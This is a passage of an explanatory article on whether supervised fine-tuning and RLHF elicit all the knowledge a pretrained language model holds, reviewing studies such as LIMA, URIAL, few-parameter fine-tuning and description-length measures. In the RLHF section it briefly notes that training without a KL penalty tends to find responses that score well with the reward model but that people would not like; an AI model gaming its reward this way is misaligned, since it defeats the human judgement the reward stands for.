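# Do Supervised Fine-Tuning and RLHF Elicit All That a Language Model Knows?

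## What do supervised fine-tuning and RLHF do to a pretrained model?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. In pretraining, developers train it to predict an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and it learns facts about the world in the process. In post-training, they train it further to answer requests, mainly by having it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and by rewarding answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, and researchers disagree about whether it brings out everything the model learned in pretraining.

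### Pretraining and the base model

Text enters the model as tokens, chunks that are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide for researchers outside the field, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in that vocabulary. After "The study found that", in Barolo's illustration, "participants" might get 8% and "women" 6%, with the rest spread thinly over thousands of others. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really comes next in the document and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token likelier. For a document $x$ of $T$ tokens, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

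$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position $t$. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

A network that predicts the word after "The capital of Australia is" better than chance must hold some information about Australia in its weights, even though nobody labels facts during pretraining. Over trillions of tokens, the network accumulates a great deal of such information. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can draw from its weights alone, without consulting documents or a search engine.

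Pretraining produces a base model, and nothing in the pretraining loss favours answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with the same question about Germany, and then about Italy, instead of naming the city. This is a sensible prediction, since questions on the web often appear in lists. But it doesn't answer the question, and we can't tell from it whether the model stores the word "Paris" in connection with France.

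A different prompt can settle that. Lambert also shows what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, wrote after the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush, then continued with jumbled web text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, gave his name and dates of office in two sentences and stopped. The base model could therefore give this fact without any post-training, provided the prompt looked like text in which the fact would come next.

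*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the underlying problem an objective mismatch, because pretraining rewards a model for capturing the statistics of text, while a user wants a particular goal met. For many tasks, nobody can write the user's goal as a formula to train on directly, so developers either show the model good answers or have people judge the answers it produces.

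### Supervised fine-tuning

For SFT, developers collect pairs of an instruction $x$ and a good response $y$. People wrote most of the early examples; other language models now write many of them. The loss, which *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) states in its standard form and averages over the dataset, is the negative log-probability of the response tokens given the instruction:

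$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This is the pretraining loss applied to different data and summed only over the reply. Each example consists of a request and a reply, with special tokens marking where each begins and ends. As Lambert explains, because the sum leaves out the request, the model learns to write replies but not users' questions.

Suppose we fine-tune a base model to answer the France question with "The capital of France is Paris." The base model gives "The" a probability of only 0.05 as the first word after the question, because it predicts another question, but it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 after "The capital of France is". "The" then contributes 3.0 to the loss and "Paris" contributes 0.02, so nearly all the pressure on the weights is to start an answer and almost none is to learn the fact. If the base model had not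 stored the fact, "Paris" would also have had a large loss, and the same procedure would have taught the model the fact. So what SFT teaches depends on both what the examples contain and what the model already knows.

Fine-tuning datasets vary widely in size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 instructions to fine-tune GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, as the first step in making InstructGPT. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million.

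### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

SFT requires people to write good responses, while RLHF requires them to recognise good responses, which is often easier. The InstructGPT work is still the standard account of RLHF.

Ouyang and colleagues first generated several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly with models that had already gone through SFT. About 40 contractors then ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

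The comparisons then serve to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. It turns differences between these numbers into predicted preferences. If $y_w$ is the response that the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the predicted chance of that preference is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

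Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which raises the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

In the last step the language model generates responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become likelier. The objective is

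$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the model at the start of this step, normally the SFT model. The second term, the KL divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from the model in training. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this difference. The objective includes the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Without some restraint, training tends to find responses that score well but that people would not like.

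Human preference, and therefore the reward based on it, is a poor measure of how much knowledge a model stores. Contractors preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to responses from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, though larger models generally store more knowledge. Between models of equal size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues added a few worked examples to the start of GPT-3's prompt, so a better prompt closed part of the gap without any training.

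Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. According to Lambert, DPO solves the same optimisation problem with fewer parts.

### Rewards from checkable answers, and the scale of it all

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also generates responses and reinforces them, but the reward comes from a check, such as whether a final number matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. Current models usually go through SFT, preference training and RLVR, though *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers often skip preference training in reasoning and agent work.

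Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and the intermediate versions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a "Think" version that writes out its thinking before its final answer. It went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The order varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists reinforcement learning before DPO for another open model, Apertus 1.5.

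Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning of either sort works only on responses that the model itself produces. *What Broke & Why* describes a model that was supposed to learn to issue search queries. Before any SFT, all its queries were malformed, so every attempt failed in the same way and the reward stayed flat. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed, and reinforcement learning could then reinforce them. The same should hold for facts, since reinforcement learning can't reinforce a correct answer that never appears among the sampled responses.

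Post-training is smaller than pretraining, but how much smaller depends on the measure. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, less than 1% as many. The gap in training time is much narrower. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight version took about 47 days to pretrain and about nine to post-train. Post-training took that long partly because they ran each stage several times with different settings. Lambert puts the post-training of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, at about 5% of its total computation and expects the share to keep growing.

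The phases are also less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and examples of thinking in a late part of base training, so the Olmo 3 base models had already been trained on questions with answers before post-training began.

### From probabilities to answers

A model outputs probabilities for the next token, and its operator has to choose a rule for turning them into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so it gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, usually after an adjustment called temperature. Temperatures below 1 favour the likely tokens even more, while temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

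Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia assigns 60% probability to Sydney, 30% to Canberra and 10% to Melbourne (treating each name as one token). Greedy decoding picks Sydney every time, so a test that uses it marks the answer wrong. Sampling at temperature 1 gives the correct answer, Canberra, three times in ten. At temperature 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, this falls to about two in ten.

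A third way to score the same model is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the value for a single question as $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance that one sample is correct. For the Canberra question with $k=10$, that is $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%. The same model can therefore score 0, 30 or 97% on the same question, depending on the scoring rule.

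In practice nobody knows $p$. Testers draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

a method that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to OpenAI's paper on Codex, an early code-writing model. With two correct answers in 20 samples, pass@5 comes to 45%. The calculation assumes that the samples are independent of one another.

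A high pass@k does not prove that a model knows the answer, because it can result from guessing. On a question with four options, random guessing reaches 94% at $k=10$. Luck is a much weaker explanation when the answer is a working program or an obscure surname. Even then, a user who gets ten different answers still has to work out which one to believe.

### Two claims

Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge or abilities it already has. When people ask whether post-training elicits what a model knows, they often conflate two claims. The first is that post-training adds little knowledge, which is close to what researchers call the superficial alignment hypothesis. The second is that post-training gives access to all the knowledge the model already has.

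Either claim can be true without the other. Imagine a base model that stores 1,000 facts. If post-training adds ten and the finished model produces 700 when asked, the first claim is true and the second is false. If post-training adds 500 and the finished model produces all 1,500, the first is false and the second is true.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, shows how easily the claim that post-training draws out existing capabilities can be mistaken for the claim that it draws out all of them. It says the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining and so had limited ability to teach anything new. That supports only the first claim, and OpenAI did not say that the unlocking was complete. Lambert writes that the base model sets most of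 a finished model's potential and that post-training's job is to cultivate all of it, which describes an aim. Lambert also thinks that the base model will probably set most of the potential only when post-training is light, as developers of the leading models spend more and more computation on reinforcement learning.

The second claim matters to anyone who tests models, because a tester sees only the abilities that the current post-training brings out, and someone else may later train the same base model differently. Lambert gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute. The institute released a second version that changed mainly the post-training, and the average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. We cannot tell from the average alone whether the new training taught the model more or the old training had left more of the base model's abilities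 unused. Either way, the first score was a bad guide to what one could get out of that base model.

A user who asks for the capital of Australia and reads "Sydney" cannot see that the model gave Canberra a 30% probability, and has no reason to suspect that the same model might correctly complete an encyclopedia's sentence about Australia's capital.

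## Does post-training add knowledge or only format and style?

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the best-known answer, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue many kinds of text found on the web, such as encyclopedia entries, forum arguments, homework and advertising. On this view, post-training mostly gets it to write one kind, helpful replies.

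### A thousand examples

If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough. To test this, Zhou and colleagues put together 1,000 prompts with responses: 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 stories and poems from Reddit, 50 items from an existing collection of language tasks and 200 examples they wrote themselves. The prompts were varied, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on these examples, which totaled about 750,000 tokens, and did no reinforcement learning.

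Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models from April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. In the most informative comparison, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model, LLaMA 65B, on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a larger and less carefully chosen dataset. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA.

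To test whether LIMA did well only on formats it had seen in training, Zhou and colleagues graded 20 responses to prompts with no similar training example. Nine (45%) were excellent, seven were acceptable and four (20%) failed. In a random sample of 50 prompts, 50% of the responses were excellent and 12% failed. The difference is small, though 20 responses is a tiny sample.

LIMA's fine-tuning set could not have contained the knowledge needed for 300 unrelated prompts, so most of the knowledge in its responses must have come from pretraining. But the crowd workers only judged which response they preferred, and nobody counted how many of the facts stored in LLaMA the fine-tuned model could state.

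Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that preference judgements can favour a much less accurate model. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths problems with worked solutions. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, using the judging prompt from the LIMA work, it preferred the LIMA copy's response in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy's in 0.24%.

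### Prompting a base model to follow instructions

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues prompted base models without changing their weights. Their fixed prompt, called URIAL, contains a description of a helpful and honest assistant followed by three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all. OpenAI's models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. With this prompt, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, while its official instruction-tuned version averaged 4.44. The base Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with the prompt, compared with 4.67 for the version Meta trained with RLHF. The prompt raised the smaller Llama 2 7B from 2.90 to 4.33, slightly below its RLHF version's 4.47.

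They also compared base and post-trained models token by token. The post-trained model wrote an answer by greedy decoding. Then, at each position, they showed the base model the question and the answer so far, and noted where it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen. Over 1,000 examples, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". In one example, the answer was "Chihuahua", and the base model gave it once the text began "Thank you for asking! The".

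This is good evidence that the two models share most of their knowledge, but I would not read the percentages as the share of an answer that post-training left unchanged. The base model always continues text that the post-trained model has written, so it never has to reach the answer on its own. Some tokens also matter much more than others. If the two models disagree on only one token in fifty, and that token is a digit in a sum, their agreement is 98% even though one answer is right and the other is wrong.

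Lin and colleagues also report a case in which post-training seems to have made a fact harder to elicit. When asked whether Facebook had changed its company name, Mistral 7B with the URIAL prompt correctly gave the new name, Meta, while the instruction-tuned version said the name had not changed. Lin and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the model forget the fact. Fine-tuning may equally have left the fact in place and changed what the model says when asked, and one example is not enough to tell which happened.

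Prompting did less well when *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024) tested it on more models. On MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up and answers are scored out of 10, Llama 3 70B got 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after Meta's post-training. GPT-4 got 6.50 as a base model with URIAL and 8.99 after post-training. Much of the gap came from the follow-up questions, for which the URIAL prompt has no examples. Extending the prompt's examples to two turns raised the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44.

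They also found that much of the base model's performance depended on the decoding settings. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Its instruction-tuned version scored 8.06. So a base model can already follow many instructions with suitable decoding settings, though post-training still improves its answers. Because MT-Bench grades the whole response, we can't tell from the scores alone whether that improvement includes added knowledge.

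### The hypothesis restated in bits

This debate is difficult partly because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" have no agreed meaning. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace all three terms with the length of a computer program.

A task $T$ in their sense has a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For grade-school maths, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ is its average over the inputs, and the complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches this score:

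$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

For maths problems at 90%, this is presumably a large number, since the program has to handle English, plan a solution and calculate. Now suppose that the program may use a language model with weights $\theta$, and that the weights don't count towards its length. This gives the conditional complexity:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

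The difference $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many tasks of practical interest, $C(T_\delta)$ is large but $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small, even at a high score $\delta$.

Any program that works gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, which no algorithm can compute in general. We can write such a program in three ways, each based on an older argument for the hypothesis. The first, based on Zhou and colleagues' argument from few examples, contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers. It uses the model to compress the examples, so a token takes fewer bits if the model gives it a higher probability (one bit at a probability of 0.5). The second, based on other researchers' argument that fine-tuning needs to change few parameters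 (weights), contains a small set of extra weights, at 16 bits each or fewer. The third, based on Lin and colleagues' argument, contains a compressed prompt. We can measure the length of all three in bits and compare them directly. In the experiments, prompts did best among the shortest programs, training examples in the middle range and extra weights among the longest.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran these experiments on Olmo 3 and on SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights. They mostly started from checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) that predate the late stage of base training, when developers often mix in instruction data. With an empty prompt, these models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes), most of it ordinary Python code, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French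 translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

Reading comprehension and arithmetic can't fit into 545 bytes, so almost all of what solved those problems was already in the pretrained weights. In this sense, the model had the knowledge. But the empty prompt brought out less than half of it, so having knowledge in the weights does not guarantee a correct answer.

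Pretrained checkpoints needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. The smaller Olmo 3 needed about 0.6 megabytes on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on IFEval, a test of whether responses obey rules such as "use only lowercase". SmolLM3 kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, program length made little difference beyond about a kilobyte. The best scores also rose, for example from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K.

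The 6.2-gigabyte figure is almost uninformative as an upper bound on what it takes to adapt SmolLM3's existing weights. The model has 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, or about 6 gigabytes, so a program of that length can contain a complete new set. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their whole maths training set at about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes, and a program that contained the data and repeated the training should not need to be much longer. I would therefore take megabytes as the better guide to the program length needed for full access.

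The developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could also explain some of the drop to a kilobyte. A short program is enough to make a model do a task it has already been trained on. The late stage of base training may explain some of the drop too, since the pretrained checkpoints seem to come from before it.

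More generally, a short program doesn't mean easy access, because the definition measures the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A safe's combination is also short, but it is hard to find by guessing. To find their programs, Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed training examples with known answers, and they tried many settings. A user who types a question into a chat window has no such examples and runs no such search.

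### A handful of parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) takes the argument from few parameters to an extreme by fine-tuning only a few randomly chosen parameters. It reports that training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If the pretrained model scored 20% on a task and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, a model with 100 trained parameters might reach 50%. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap.

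At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes. Because they were chosen at random, they are unlikely to be where the model stores its knowledge of the task. More plausibly, changing them shifts the model's computation enough for it to use knowledge stored elsewhere. However, the reported result is the best case, and it still leaves half the gap open at this size.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate method to train even fewer parameters, just 13 numbers totaling 26 bytes. A fixed formula turns these numbers into small changes throughout the network. With reinforcement learning, they raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. They suggest that SFT needs more trainable parameters because it makes the model absorb every detail of the example solutions,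 including those that don't matter for getting the answer right.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. But the starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, so the result is weak evidence about how much a base model needs. The size of the gain on GSM8K is also uncertain. In another comparison, Morris and colleagues use other researchers' baseline, in which the model scores 88% before this training, and that would make the gain less than four points. The gains were larger on harder maths tests, where training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the average improvement from full training. Meta's Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems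 in pretraining.

If training only a few parameters produces a behaviour, the behaviour could also be easy for any model to learn, whether or not it was there before. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a control for this. Testers train a random fraction of a model's parameters, divide the resulting score by the score from training all of them, and repeat this on similar models that should not have the behaviour. If the first model gets 60% of the full effect and the control models get 55%, there is little reason to think that training uncovered an existing behaviour. Experiments without such a control are weaker evidence of stored knowledge.

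### More examples and new facts

Raghavendra and colleagues dispute the hypothesis because more fine-tuning data keeps improving accuracy. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6.

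They then had GPT-4o sort the mistakes on the maths problems and the multi-step questions. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of several thousand. So a model can seem fully trained after 100 examples because its answers are formatted correctly, even though many of them are still wrong.

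This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches only format, but it does not show that fine-tuning taught the models to reason. The same curve would appear if each batch of examples made existing abilities a little more reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this, writing that models may improve their reasoning or learn to apply it. In a later summary of the work, Raghavendra describes the gains from further SFT as small compared with the cost of the data.

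Their experiment with new facts is harder to explain away. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote two questions about each. One was about the fact itself, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They compared the base model with a copy that had first been fine-tuned on older multi-step questions, which contained none of the news.

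| Accuracy on the 100 events | Direct question | Question with a further step |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before the news | 8% | 12% |
| Copy with reasoning training, before the news | 32% | 27% |
| Base model, fine-tuned on the news | 65% | 37% |
| Copy with reasoning training, fine-tuned on the news | 81% | 55% |

Fine-tuning evidently can add facts. The direct questions were the training prompts, so the 65% and 81% partly measure memorisation, but the questions that required a further step were new. To answer the one about Cyrus's father, the model had to combine a fact from fine-tuning with one from pretraining, and the copy with reasoning training did this more often. That copy also did better before seeing any of the news, which suggests its reasoning training drew out some facts the base model already held, or at least made it guess better.

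Zhou and colleagues wrote that a model learns its knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining, and 100 news items are very few compared with everything in a pretraining corpus. Raghavendra and colleagues refute a stronger claim, that a model learns its knowledge entirely in pretraining and a few examples saturate its performance on a task. They don't refute the weaker claim, because it allows exceptions and sets no limit on their number.

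Lambert takes a middle position in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a blog post. Post-training, in this account, extracts and amplifies useful behaviour that is already latent in the base model. Lambert compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a new chassis and engine and then gains more from months of adjustments than it did from the new car. Even so, Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because drawing out latent behaviour can change much more than style. With reinforcement learning on maths problems, a base model can learn to write out long chains of thought and then do better on a whole range of reasoning tests. (Whether such training creates new abilities is a separate dispute.)

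Lambert also argues that a pretrained model has more potential than simple fine-tuning on narrow examples can bring out. A weakness of this account is that it is hard to prove wrong. Lambert concedes that it is difficult to know when a skill is entirely new and advises assuming that the model has met it in pretraining, but if that is always assumed, every skill that appears after post-training counts as elicited.

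Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a measure that might decide such cases. As a model trains on $n$ examples, they record its loss on each answer just before it trains on that answer. They add up these losses and subtract what $n$ fresh examples would cost the finished model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

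Here $\ell$ is the loss in bits, $\theta_{i-1}$ the weights just before example $i$, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ the average loss of the finished model on new examples. The result is the amount of generally useful information the model took from the data. Suppose training on 100 examples brings the loss down to 1 bit per answer. If the loss is 8 bits on the first answer, 3 on the second and 1 on each of the others, the total excess is 9 bits. If the loss falls slowly and averages 4 bits over the whole run, the excess is 300 bits. The quick drop suggests that training only had to identify the task, while the slow drop suggests that the model had to learn it. Training on random labels gives a value near zero, because nothing learned from them helps with new examples.

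*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to several model families and to tasks from arithmetic to science questions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge. The measure distinguishes eliciting from teaching better than the number of examples or the final accuracy does. Donoway and colleagues point out that both of those can be the same whether a model is learning something new or using knowledge it already had.

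### How deep the changes go

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) examines where in the network post-training makes its changes. A language model's many layers process a text and produce a list of numbers $h_t$ at each position. A final matrix $W$ converts this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues kept a base model's layers fixed and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to the final matrix, so that the scores $(W + \Delta W)h_t$ would give probabilities as close as possible to those of the post-trained model. This correction can replace one word with another but cannot change how the layers process the text. They call what it captures superficial knowledge.

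| Llama 2 | Base model | With new output matrix | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: GSM8K, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 13B: GSM8K, correct | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| 7B: TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13B: TruthfulQA, true and informative | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| 7B: harmful requests, unsafe responses | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 13B: harmful requests, unsafe responses | 80% | 0% | 0% |

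Changing which words the model chose at the output was enough to stop the unsafe responses. It also produced 58% of the improvement in maths on average, and 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

In one of their examples, the base model still got the final addition wrong with the new output matrix. A customer buys three dozen donuts at \$68 per dozen, two dozen cupcakes at \$80 per dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at \$55 per dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered \$203. With the new output matrix, it correctly calculated the cost of each purchase as \$204, \$160 and \$330, but added them up to \$894. The post-trained model gave the correct total, \$694. Even after the post-trained model's correct steps, the base model would have written 8 instead of 6 as the first digit of the total. A token count like the one Lin and colleagues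 used would record this difference as a single shifted position.

The missing part does not necessarily come from post-training. The base model may have been able to add the numbers but failed to do so, and a change to the output matrix comes too late in the computation to correct that. The experiment measures how much of post-training happens at the last step, not how much of it is new knowledge.

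Other work also finds changes inside the network. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) reports that post-training leaves facts stored in the same places but adapts the base model's internal representations of knowledge and develops new ones. *Represented but misread* reports that post-training altered early layers and how a question draws on the text before it, and that this affected the quality of the model's judgements. In some models, including Gemma 3 and the Think version of Olmo 3, less information was available at the point of answering than before post-training. The study concludes that the hypothesis holds for how a model represents a text, but not for the model as a whole. This fits badly with the claim that post-training changes only format and style, but it is compatible with the claim that post-training adds little knowledge.

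### What the definition in bits settles

Vergara-Browne and colleagues have a good reply to Chen and colleagues, which is that they see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a change to the last matrix can bring it out. When they trained only the output layer of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 on GSM8K, the resulting program was long and inaccurate compared with their others. The output matrix of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million entries, so changing only that matrix is not a small change. A prompt of a few hundred bits affects the computation in every layer and can improve maths performance more. The failure of changes to the output matrix is therefore no evidence that post-training supplied the ability to reason.

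Their definition also helps interpret studies that measure the size of a fine-tuning update by the weights it changes. One such study compressed updates to about one bit per weight, which for SmolLM3 would be 3 billion bits. The maths training set is only a hundredth of that size, and fine-tuning can't extract more information from a dataset than it contains.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues address the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues by building the target score $\delta$ into the definition, so a task can need only a short program to reach 78% but a much longer one to reach 90%. They found it hard to push the larger Olmo 3 much beyond 78.4% on GSM8K even with their longest programs, and they suggest that saturating the task may take considerably more information. Their results agree with what Raghavendra and colleagues found, but their version of the hypothesis no longer predicts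 that a few examples are enough for the best performance. They also decline to set a program length or score that would count as superficial, so no single measurement could refute the new version.

New facts remain a problem for the definition, because a short program can contain them. A name that the model gives a probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits to store, so a 151-kilobyte program could hold about 60,000 names that the model never learned. This doesn't affect the maths results, because the test problems were new and stored answers would not have helped. But for a fixed list of 1,000 factual questions, a short program does not prove that the answers were in the weights.

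How much the program grows as the list gets longer could distinguish these cases. If the model stores the facts and can recall them, the same prompt asking for short answers works for ten questions or 1,000. If it lacks them, each further question adds about 20 bits to the program. Facts that the model stores but recalls only after a particular hint would fall somewhere in between, because the program would have to contain the hints. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested maths, translation, instruction following and judging whether one sentence follows from another, none of which measures the recall of individual facts.

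## How far does instruction tuning carry beyond the instructions it was trained on?

Nobody can write a tuning example for every request a user might make, so instruction tuning is useful only if its effects carry over to requests outside the tuning data. Sceptics suspect that a tuned model handles only requests similar to its tuning examples, and that any knowledge it has that is relevant to other requests stays unused.

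The first researchers to use instruction tuning tested this by leaving tasks out of the training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a review, describes how they combined 62 datasets, with up to 30,000 examples from each. They removed one type of task, such as translation, fine-tuned a model on the rest and then tested it on the type they had removed. Large models improved at the missing task but small ones did not, perhaps because learning the other tasks used up all their capacity. The training still consisted of varied instructions with suitable answers, and later experiments removed much more from it.

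### Responses without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two base models, Llama 2 7B and an early version of OLMo 7B, on the responses in the LIMA dataset, with an empty string in place of each instruction. Such training can teach a model what responses look like but not which response belongs to which instruction. In a blog post of the same name, Hewitt recalls expecting the model to produce nonsense and running the experiment only to make sure that it didn't work.

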